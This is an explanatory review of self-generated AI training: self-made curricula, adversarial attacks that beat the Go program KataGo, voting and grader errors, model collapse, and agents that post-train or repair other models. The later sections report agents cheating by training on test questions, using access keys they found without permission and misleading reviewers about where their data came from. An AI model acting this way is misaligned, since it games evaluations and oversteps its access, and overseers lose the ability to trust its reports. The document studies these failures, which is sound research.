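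The world's best model has no stronger model to learn from. To imitate this, Liang and colleagues used a teacher they considered weaker than its student overall, and the student still improved. If the teacher gives a wrong answer, the student rarely gives the same one, so the problem looks too hard and step 5 removes it. But the "weak" teacher outscored the student in six of the seven mathematical topics they tested, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the method would work for a student that is better than its teacher at everything.

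### Reflecting on failed answers

A model might learn more from a failure if it could work out what went wrong. He, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *TTSR*, built a system that tries to do this while training on the questions of a test, without seeing the answers. It relies on the idea that finding a mistake in existing reasoning is usually easier than solving the problem from scratch. One model alternates between the roles of Student and Teacher:

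1. The Student answers each question 16 times, and the most common answer stands in for the truth.
2. The Teacher reads a sample of the attempts that disagreed with the majority. It describes what was wrong with the reasoning, when the problem occurs and how to recognise it.
3. The Teacher writes two variants of each question that target those weaknesses.
4. The Student trains on both the original questions and the variants.

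If a share *s* of the Student's answers to a variant match the majority answer, the Teacher's reward is 4s(1 − s), minus a penalty for writing near-copies. The reward is highest when half of the answers match.

The system also keeps a list of up to ten weaknesses and removes any that haven't appeared for more than three rounds. It turns the three most persistent into a short note of advice that the Student sees before each question.

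The variants were much closer to the right difficulty than the original questions. On the 2025 AIME, only 8.3% of the original questions produced between 20% and 80% agreement, compared with 64.2% of the variants. Average scores rose by 11.7 to 15.6 points, depending on the starting model. Much of the gain came from voting alone. One model with 8 billion parameters gained 11.9 points in total, but an earlier method that trained on votes about the original questions scored only 4.1 points lower.

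These gains aren't comparable with those of the other systems, because the model trained on the same questions it was later tested on. The vote also determines which answers count as failures. If nine of the 16 answers share a mistake and the other seven are right, the Teacher will look for flaws in correct reasoning, and the training will make correct answers less common.

The same kind of process could fill gaps in knowledge. *ALAS* (Atreja, 2025) describes an agent that plans a syllabus, collects facts from the web, trains a model on questions about them and returns to topics where the model did badly. Atreja reports that average accuracy on recent developments rose from 15% to 90%. But the preprint has a placeholder in place of one of its results, so its figures deserve little weight.

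### Getting past a plateau

A model that stops improving may have reached its limit, or it may need different problems. *Question Begets Question* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could solve only 5.6% of AIME problems from 2025 and 2026.

Training on 1,005 problems from earlier years raised the model's contest score to 11.5%. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote about 5,000 similar problems. Training on those brought the score to only about 12%, although the trained model's average reward on them nearly doubled, from 0.28 to 0.54.

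The alternative was a curriculum of 20 rounds. In each round, the model attempted each of its current problems 16 times, and the ones it solved eight to 15 times became seeds. GPT-5-mini turned each seed into several new problems that needed the same skill. For example, it turned a question about how many zeros 100! ends in into the same question in base 12, which requires counting factors of both 2 and 3. The model trained on 300 of the new problems, and some of these became seeds for the next round.

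| Training | AIME score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Original problems | 11.5% |
| Original problems and simple variants | 12.1% |
| Curriculum problems in random order | 14.4% |
| Curriculum problems in their original order | 16.5% |

The training runs in the last two rows used the same 6,000 problems and the same amount of training. The model was still improving at the end when the problems came in their original order, but it stopped improving about 70% of the way through when they came in random order.

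This suggests that the plateau was not a fixed limit of the model, but a difference of two points is only about one more correct answer on a test of 60 problems. The researchers evaluated each trained model three times but did not repeat the training, so a lucky training run could explain part of the difference. The ordered curriculum was also slightly behind after 80% of the training and gained its whole lead in the last 20%.

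When Bao and colleagues started from harder problems, which the model solved between one and seven times in 16, the final score was only 11.4%. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the hardest of their new problems produced the longest-lasting gains. This may be because Liang and colleagues added new problems only once, whereas Bao and colleagues kept deriving new problems from earlier ones. Bao and colleagues' harder curriculum was ahead at first and reached 14.2% halfway through, but then lost its gains.

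The main curriculum also helped with 499 older AIME problems that had never served as seeds and that the model had failed in every earlier attempt. After the curriculum, the model solved them 5.3% of the time. However, it had seen worked solutions to most of them before the curriculum began, so this is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems.

The curriculum that Bao and colleagues call "self-evolving" depends on an outside teacher, GPT-5-mini. It wrote every new problem and its answer, as well as the worked solutions that the model was trained on at the start. The model contributed only its successes and failures, which guided what GPT-5-mini wrote next.

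### What theory says about choosing one's own problems

Experiments with a few models can't show whether self-chosen curricula work in general. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that choosing which existing problems to study can greatly reduce the resources needed for learning.

In the first result, a student learns from a teacher's worked solutions. The student attempts the problems, a verifier marks its answers, and the teacher solves only problems that the student got wrong. A new model trains on those solutions, then votes on answers with the earlier models. Each new model removes a fixed share of the remaining errors, so the student needs few rounds to become very accurate.

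Let *d* measure the complexity of what the student could learn, and let ε be the error rate it is aiming for. Ignoring smaller factors, the number of worked solutions it needs is:

- **Without a curriculum:** d / ε
- **With a curriculum:** d × log(1/ε)

To reduce errors from 10% to 0.1%, a student would need 100 times as many worked solutions without a curriculum, but only three times as many with one. With a curriculum, it would still have to attempt about as many problems as without one, but checking answers takes less work than writing solutions.

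A second result covers reinforcement learning without a teacher, where *C* measures how hard it is to get correct reasoning out of the starting model. A curriculum reduces the number of attempts from roughly *dC*/ε to *dC* + *d*/ε. If *C* is 1,000 and the target error rate ε is 1%, the number falls from 100,000*d* to 1,100*d*. But if the model can never produce the correct reasoning, *C* is infinite and the result gives no finite bound.

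The proofs assume that the verifier is always right and that a perfect model exists among those the student could learn. The result for worked solutions also assumes a perfect teacher. Its simplest and strongest form requires that each problem have only one right answer and that each model always give the same response to a given problem. The proofs assume nothing about how difficult the problems are.

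*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the learner make its own problems by cutting long ones into pieces. The task is to predict the state of a simple machine after *T* steps. At each step, the machine reads an input and changes its state according to a fixed rule that the learner isn't given. For example, the machine might add each input to a running total on a clock face.

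A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without an error about 35% of the time, but 100 steps only about 0.003% of the time. If it practised on 100-step problems, it would almost never produce a success to learn from. It could instead become reliable at ten-step problems, then join ten of them together. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a starting model needs some success only on the short pieces, not on the whole problem.

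They also consider a learner that can ask for the machine's true state at any step. In the usual approach, the learner asks about every step, so the number of questions grows in proportion to *T*. With their curriculum, the number grows more slowly than any fixed power of *T*, such as its square root.

These proofs apply only to machines with no randomness, whose next state depends entirely on the current state and the next input. That property makes every piece of a long problem a complete problem in itself. The authors acknowledge that these are strong simplifications, since language models can look back over everything they have read and often give different answers to the same prompt. Many real tasks also don't divide this neatly. A negotiator's best reply, for example, may depend on a promise made weeks earlier.

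### What people still supplied

Some of these systems advertise that they use no training data. They mean that people did not prepare the practice problems. Every system except AlphaZero began with a language model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. They needed other help too:

| System | Help from people, other models and tools |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game, search method, network design |
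| Absolute Zero | Python, three kinds of puzzle, filters for bad programs, one very simple example |
| R-Zero | Instructions to write contest mathematics, voting rule, measure of similarity |
| R-Few | A few human examples and a set of human-written tasks |
| Dr. Zero | A search engine |
| SwS | At least 12,000 problems with answers, plus larger models to write and check new ones |
| TTSR | The test questions, voting rule, format for describing weaknesses |
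| ALAS | A subject to study, web sources, commercial research and training services |
| Question Begets Question | 1,005 contest problems with answers, five ways to vary a problem, GPT-5-mini |

People also designed the rewards, chose the subjects and decided how each system would check its answers. TTSR can identify a kind of geometry it needs to practice, but it can't add medicine to its subjects and arrange for someone to mark its diagnoses.

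## Which weaknesses self-made training repairs and which it misses

Systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero raised their average test scores, but an average can rise while a particular weakness in reasoning remains. To fix a weakness by generating its own training, a system has to detect the weakness, tell correct attempts from incorrect ones, and learn something that also works on new problems. Failure to detect a weakness has been well studied in Go, where programs trained by self-play became far stronger than any person but still lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

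### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

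In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It could give KataGo's network any position and receive the network's output, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers.

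The adversary first exploited a loophole in the scoring. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. After a simple rule stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, the adversary found a much deeper flaw. It coaxed KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often saw the danger only one move before the capture. The trick worked just as well against KataGo without the patch:

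| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Longer searches help KataGo against the adversary, but searching ten million visits takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the adversary still loses to human amateurs.

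People can use the ring trick too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo without computer help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it nine free stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

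### Why self-play missed the trap

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, and was over 70% confident that it was roughly right. Large rings in danger of capture are so rare that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. A network can judge nearly all other groups with a shortcut, such as following the connected stones and adding up the empty points beside them. On a ring, this count never ends, so the network may overestimate the group's room. Wu thinks such a shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so very few games could teach the network a better method.

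Self-play makes the problem worse because the same network plays both sides. KataGo can't learn that a ring is in danger unless an opponent captures one. But its opponent also evaluates the ring as safe, so it rarely tries to capture it. The mistake doesn't make either side lose, so the results of the games don't correct it.

An equal opponent keeps the games at the right difficulty, but KataGo's case shows that this isn't enough if the games never include the situations a player misjudges.

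Language models that train on their own votes could miss weaknesses in a similar way. R-Zero gives its question-writer no reward for a question on which all ten answers agree, and TTSR looks for mistakes only in answers that differ from the majority. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, neither system will detect the weakness.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where the ring trap was already under way. This was enough to stop the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a later version of KataGo using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, it won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

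Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the attacker, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the kind of network KataGo uses, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

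| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from trap positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from trap positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from trap positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
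| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In a new flaw called the "gift", KataGo needlessly let its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped it from taking a stone back. The attacker needed only 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

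The repairs mostly did not work against new rings. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against, but not new ones whose rings differed in size or in the arrangement of stones inside. To a person, these differences are subtle and make the trap no harder to avoid. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea behind the trap, which amateurs pick up easily.

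Wu attributed the problem partly to the network's design. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against that part of his explanation, but not against his point about rare positions. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration.

The Go researchers also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. The main difficulty was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing power because it searches for situations a system handles badly without training an opponent. An AI could run a search like this on itself. The Go results therefore show that a self-training system needs to look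 for its own failures as well as practise against itself, not that it can't notice its gaps.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found similar weaknesses in programs trained by self-play on poker and other smaller games. The programs did much worse when an attacker chose which of their actions to block than when actions were blocked at random, and longer training didn't help them recover. But this attacker could change what its victim was allowed to do, which no opponent in Go can.

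People have also beaten KataGo without a hidden trap, though only with a head start. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two games out of three with a two-stone handicap (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). The handicap is worth about 18 points. Shin said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). In the deciding game, he focused on holding territory rather than fighting, a sensible way to protect a lead. His win is evidence of how far ahead KataGo is in ordinary play, whereas Pelrine won from far behind because KataGo had a reasoning gap.

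### What Go suggests about human opponents

The case supports the view that opponents could defeat a superhuman AI by exploiting its reasoning gaps. The AI's confidence would give them no warning that it was about to win or lose. But the researchers had several advantages that people facing a dangerous AI might lack:

- They had copies of KataGo and could play against them as often as they liked.
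- KataGo did not learn between games, so they could test the same weakness repeatedly.
- Losing a game cost them nothing.

Without these advantages, the flaw might have gone unnoticed for much longer. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these flaws before they did three years later. If a dangerous AI's flaws took that long to find, it could do a great deal of harm in the meantime.

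AI developers have an advantage because they have copies of their own models and can search them for weaknesses before anything goes wrong. Outsiders may be able to practise on a similar public model. The adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs, but people who understood its strategy learned to beat both. A weakness therefore seems easier to exploit in an unfamiliar system if a person can understand it.

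KataGo also had no way to respond once people had found the trap. A general-purpose model could read about its earlier defeats, avoid similar situations or ask for help. But Go should be an unusually easy setting for defending an AI, because the rules are exact, an opponent has few legal moves and KataGo is far better than any person. A system that acts in the wider world faces many more situations it could misjudge.

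### When a majority is wrong

After a system detects a weakness, it needs a way to check which of its attempted solutions are right. In Go, the rules determine who won. When no such check exists, many self-training systems rely on a vote among the attempted solutions, which makes a model's answers more consistent whether or not they are right.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question 15 times, independently, and training treats the majority answer as correct:

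| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 95% |

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model has a 70% chance of answering each of 80 ordinary questions correctly, but only a 30% chance on each of the other 20, which involve a mistake it tends to make. Its average score is 62. If training makes it always give its majority answer, its score rises to about 77, but the number it gets right among the 20 questions involving its usual mistake falls from six to one.

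These figures are invented, but they show how a vote can widen a reasoning gap while the overall score improves. A developer who checked only the average would think the training had worked. Requiring a larger majority removes uncertain cases from the training data but leaves in the mistakes the model makes consistently.

### When an automatic grader is wrong

Programming seems safer because a computer can run the code, but tests check only what someone thought to test. Reed's figure for how often human maintainers would reject code that automatic graders accept comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and maintainers are the people who decide whether to accept it.)

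METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 software projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 problems. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. For the main comparison, METR used only changes that had passed the automatic grader.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so even good code often fails a second review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader, and roughly half of the solutions that had passed the grader failed the maintainers' review.

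Maintainers rejected some solutions because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejected half weren't all wrong. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

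The study still shows a limit of self-made training. If the grader ignores readability, a model can keep improving its score without learning to write readable code. METR found some evidence of this, since maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's. But among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a real difference.

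Graders can also reject good solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a test for one particular change, so the test may reject another solution that works equally well. A model trained on such tests would learn to avoid some correct answers. METR found a wrongly rejected solution in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but the sample was small and came from a benchmark that people had already screened for such tests.

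### How much a perfect verifier helps

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles with known answers to measure how much performance a model loses by judging its own work. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Ann must be telling the truth, because if she were lying, Bob would be a knight making a false claim. Ann is therefore a knight and Bob a knave. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added person, from four with two people to 256 with eight.

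The main experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. It wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. The researchers kept only solutions on which enough of these verdicts agreed. Training then made the model more likely to write solutions like the ones it had marked correct and less likely to write ones like those it had marked incorrect. For comparison, the researchers repeated the process with a perfect verifier that used the true answers.

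The model trained on puzzles with two to five people, and the tests included puzzles with up to eight:

| Training | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Easy and harder puzzles mixed, self-judged | 72.9% | 16.7% | 41.2% |
| Easy puzzles first, self-judged | 76.2% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Easy puzzles first, perfect verifier | 84.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

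Putting the easy puzzles first added 3.6 points, and replacing the model's verdicts on its solutions with correct ones added another 8.5. The model wrote its own solutions in both cases, so most of that 8.5-point difference probably comes from mistakes in judging them. Even with perfect judging, the model failed more than 70% of the largest puzzles, so bad verdicts were not the only obstacle.

Outside checking helped most at the end, on the harder puzzles. When the model judged its own work on the easy puzzles and used the perfect verifier only on the harder ones, it reached 53.3%, as high as when it used the perfect verifier throughout. It reached at most 48.0% when it used the perfect verifier only on the easy puzzles. If this holds for other tasks, developers with limited expert time should spend it on the hardest problems the model can attempt.

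A weaker model can make itself worse. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma scored 7.8% before training on its own majority verdicts and 5.7% after. Keeping only solutions with at least 80% agreement raised the score to 8.4%, and using perfect verdicts raised it to 12.5%. When Qi and colleagues let this model revise its answers using its own feedback, it often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones.

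The 12-billion-parameter version did much better with revision. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round with a perfect verifier. This is the best evidence in the study that larger models could replace an outside judge. But the comparison used only one round with the perfect verifier and no revisions. A second round with perfect verdicts added almost seven points for the 4-billion-parameter model, so the larger model might also have improved further with one.

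Much of the improvement came from the model becoming more reliable at things it could already do. It solved more problems on the first try, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed. Self-judged training therefore seems better at fixing occasional lapses than at adding reasoning abilities the model lacks.

### Model collapse

If a model trains on its own output for many generations, rare kinds of example can disappear. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality "model collapse". Suppose a pattern occurs in one example in 1,000, and each new model trains on 1,000 random examples from the previous one. The chance that a given sample contains none is:

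0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The next model's training data therefore has a 37% chance of not containing the pattern. If that model can't produce the pattern itself, later models can't learn it from that model's output. This is a particular problem for repairing weaknesses, because the ones that remain may involve unusual cases, as KataGo's did.

Collapse is a danger mainly when machine-made examples replace the original data and nothing outside the model corrects them. If developers keep the original examples, each new model can still learn rare patterns. A reliable verifier also helps because it adds information the model didn't have, but it can't restore a kind of problem that no longer appears. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that machine-made data often stops helping, or starts to do harm, once it exceeds a critical share of the training material.

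Self-made training doesn't always lead to collapse. In the puzzle experiments, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and then 44.1% over three rounds on the easy puzzles, levelling off without falling. R-Zero's scores did fall after too many rounds, but its votes were also becoming less accurate, which may be enough to explain the decline.

### Whether practice carries over to other tasks

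A system that can check its answers only in mathematics and code could still fix weaknesses in other areas if practicing those subjects made it better at reasoning in general. There is some evidence of this. Absolute Zero got better at mathematics by training on its own code puzzles, and R-Zero got better at general reasoning by training on its own mathematics questions.

In the puzzle experiments, practice on easy problems also improved accuracy on harder ones. After one round of self-judged practice on puzzles with two or three people, Gemma's accuracy on puzzles with four or five rose from 31.0% to 45.4%. It improved less on the puzzles it had practised, where it had less room to improve. On puzzles with six to eight people, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5%. Gemma had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular puzzles, unlike KataGo when it trained on rings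 of stones.

Qi and colleagues then gave the models 20,000 problems from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and scientific questions with no simple way to check the answer. The models again judged their own work:

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 89.2% → 89.0% | 90.2% → 90.6% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.8% → 77.4% | 73.5% → 76.0% |
| Hardest mathematics (MATHHard) | 53.7% → 55.1% | 49.7% → 51.5% |
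| Word problems with tables (TabMWP) | 84.5% → 87.4% | 91.9% → 92.3% |
| Knights and knaves | 31.0% → 33.2% | 18.1% → 17.6% |

Most scores rose slightly. The last row is the clearest test of transfer, because these models had not trained on the logic puzzles. Gemma gained 2.2 points there, compared with 9.7 from one round of practice on the puzzles themselves. Qwen's small loss could be due to chance. Doubling the number of practice problems brought diminishing returns.

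In the same study, two released Absolute Zero models solved only 5.1% and 8.5% of the logic puzzles. The ordinary Qwen model solved 18.1%, but this isn't a fair comparison, because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions and Absolute Zero mostly starts from models without that training. The low scores still show that a model can do well on code and mathematics after self-made training but be bad at a simple kind of logic.

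These results are compatible if practice mainly helps a model use what it has already learned. Language models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, so practice with code may help them apply it more carefully. That would explain why Absolute Zero improved so much in a subject it hadn't practised, and why its gains depended heavily on the starting model. It would also mean practice helps much less with skills that people have rarely written down, which are the skills Reed expects AI to lack.

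None of these experiments tested transfer to long practical tasks, such as running a negotiation, and none tested Forethought's main hope, that AI will invent a better way of learning. They also used models far smaller than the best available, and the 12-billion-parameter result suggests that self-judgement improves with size.

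## How far AI systems now improve the models that follow them

Companies that build the strongest models already use AI for much of the work on the next ones. To remove a weakness from a model, someone has to notice it, build training that might fix it, and check the result. AI now does much of the building, but in most cases people still choose which weakness to work on, and they decide how to check the result.

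### How an engineer turns a failure into training

Mechanize, the maker of training environments that Reed cites, describes the usual practice in a guide for job applicants. Its engineers produce tasks for coding models. Each task works like a take-home test, with instructions, room to build a solution and a grader that scores the result. One engineer handles a task from start to finish:

1. The engineer finds something important that leading models do badly.
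2. The engineer writes a task that exposes the weakness. The grader usually combines ordinary software tests with a list of points for another model to check.
3. Leading models attempt the task many times, and the engineer works out why they fail.
4. The engineer corrects the grader until it is fair and gives consistent scores.

This takes about a week, most of it spent on the corrections. A low score can come from a bad task as well as a weak model. Mechanize wants low scores to reflect the model's weaknesses, such as settling a design question alone when it should have asked the people affected. It doesn't want a model to get zero after following a reasonable reading of the instructions, for example because it put the finished work in its own copy of a project and the grader checks only the original.

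Mechanize's engineers write little code themselves. They direct coding agents, which build features, write tests and analyse other agents' attempts. The company says it has automated parts of task creation and expects to automate more. But engineers still choose which model weakness to target, and the AI companies that buy environments from Mechanize do the training.

A model could also choose what it practises on. *From Trainee to Trainer* describes a system in which a model studies its own failures between training stages and proposes the next environment to practise in. SwS similarly chose new mathematics problems based on what a model had failed.

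### Agents that train other models

A language model is first trained on a vast amount of text, which produces a "base model" that can continue a passage but is bad at following instructions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents can do this unaided. Each agent gets a small base model, a test on which to improve the model's score, and ten hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. The agent finds its own data and chooses its own training method.

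The best agent in the original study scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained. Agents sometimes beat the developers' versions when they could concentrate on one skill. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, better than Google's own version. A developer's version has to be good at many things at once, so beating it on this one skill was fairly easy.

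Newer agents have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, includes these results for a base model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters:

| Who did the post-training | Calling functions | School arithmetic | Difficult open-ended requests | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 0% | 21.1% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 64.0% | 8.0% | 27.5% |
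| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0% | 51.5% | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 75.0% | 13.6% | 36.5% |
| Alibaba | 84.0% | 82.2% | 49.2% | 44.8% |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's version, but its results were very uneven. It beat Alibaba's version at function calls, where a program can check the answer, and did badly on open-ended requests, where a judge decides which reply is better. Opus 4.8 beat Alibaba's version on a test of medical conversations, so whether a program can check the answer doesn't explain all the results.

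In both studies, people chose the tests, and the agents trained models much weaker than themselves. Improving a small model's arithmetic does not show that an agent can find a gap in its own reasoning. A company could give the same agent a larger model to train and a bigger budget, but each experiment would then take longer and cost more, so the agent could try fewer ideas.

Some agents in the original study also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that a company had already post-trained, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found. Their cheating would have looked like a successful repair if nobody had noticed. It is a clear example of Reed's worry that an AI will raise its scores without improving the skill they are meant to measure.

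Models can also be trained to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), also from November, creates large numbers of post-training tasks and uses records of agents' work on them to train a model to do post-training better. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If this works well, it could make later repairs easier, although someone would still have to decide what to repair.

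### Repairing ten kinds of bad behaviour

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested agents on a job closer to the one that AI companies do. They chose ten faults for Claude Opus 4.8 to fix in small models from other developers:

- **Honesty:** deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, making claims that a source doesn't support, and hiding uncertainty.
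- **Security and privacy:** obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in data, and revealing personal information.
- **Other conduct:** seeking power, social bias, and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

Five copies of Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another model checked the code against the rules. The method then had about 30 minutes to train the target model on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The copies could see each other's scores and code, and usually built on what had worked.

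The experiment's rules banned training data written by Opus 4.8 or by any model larger than the target, so most methods used the target model's own answers. This makes the experiment more informative than those in which a larger model wrote the problems or supplied the solutions, because Opus 4.8 contributed ideas about training and the small target model had to improve on what it could already produce.

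The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five public tests for each fault. For each test, the researchers calculated what share of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closed 0.9 of the gap on two tests and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.63, but the geometric mean would be 0.43. If it closed none of the gap on one test, its overall score would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing a fault in one setting and ignoring the others.

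According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues found that, for all ten faults, the top method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did well in nearly all comparisons using Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations and a judge looks for bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one public test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

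For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human one for every fault, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. In a fairer test of research ability, 30 agent runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

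This is good evidence that a strong model can decide how to fix a known fault in a weaker one. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning gaps, because the study tested conduct. The researchers excluded any test on which the target model scored below 5%, in case it lacked the ability to do better. On the remaining tests, the target could therefore already behave well at least some of the time, whereas a model with a reasoning gap may never succeed.

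The repairs may also have done some damage. A method failed the check on general ability only if the loss was too big to be chance, which meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was large enough to rule out chance, but the consistency suggests a real decline. A system that repairs one weakness after another could slowly accumulate new ones if its checks are this coarse.

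The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these, the agent just retrained the same model to get a better score by luck, and in a few it tried to mislead the reviewer about where its data came from. None of the 39 was reported as a success. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying hard to hide what they did, and that an agent more determined to cheat might tamper with the scoring.

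### A weaker Claude repairs a stronger one

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This setup is much more like an AI improving its successor. The early version had received some training in good behaviour but lacked most of the training Anthropic normally gives a model before release. Sonnet could only write training data, and had to address all ten faults together without making any of them much worse.

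Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. The best contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the researchers' alignment score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a model can do useful repair work on a somewhat better one with little time and data.

However, Sonnet had been optimizing for its score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65%. The main experiments used Petri only as a final check, so learning to pass the test is a less likely explanation for their results. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company might well want to run.

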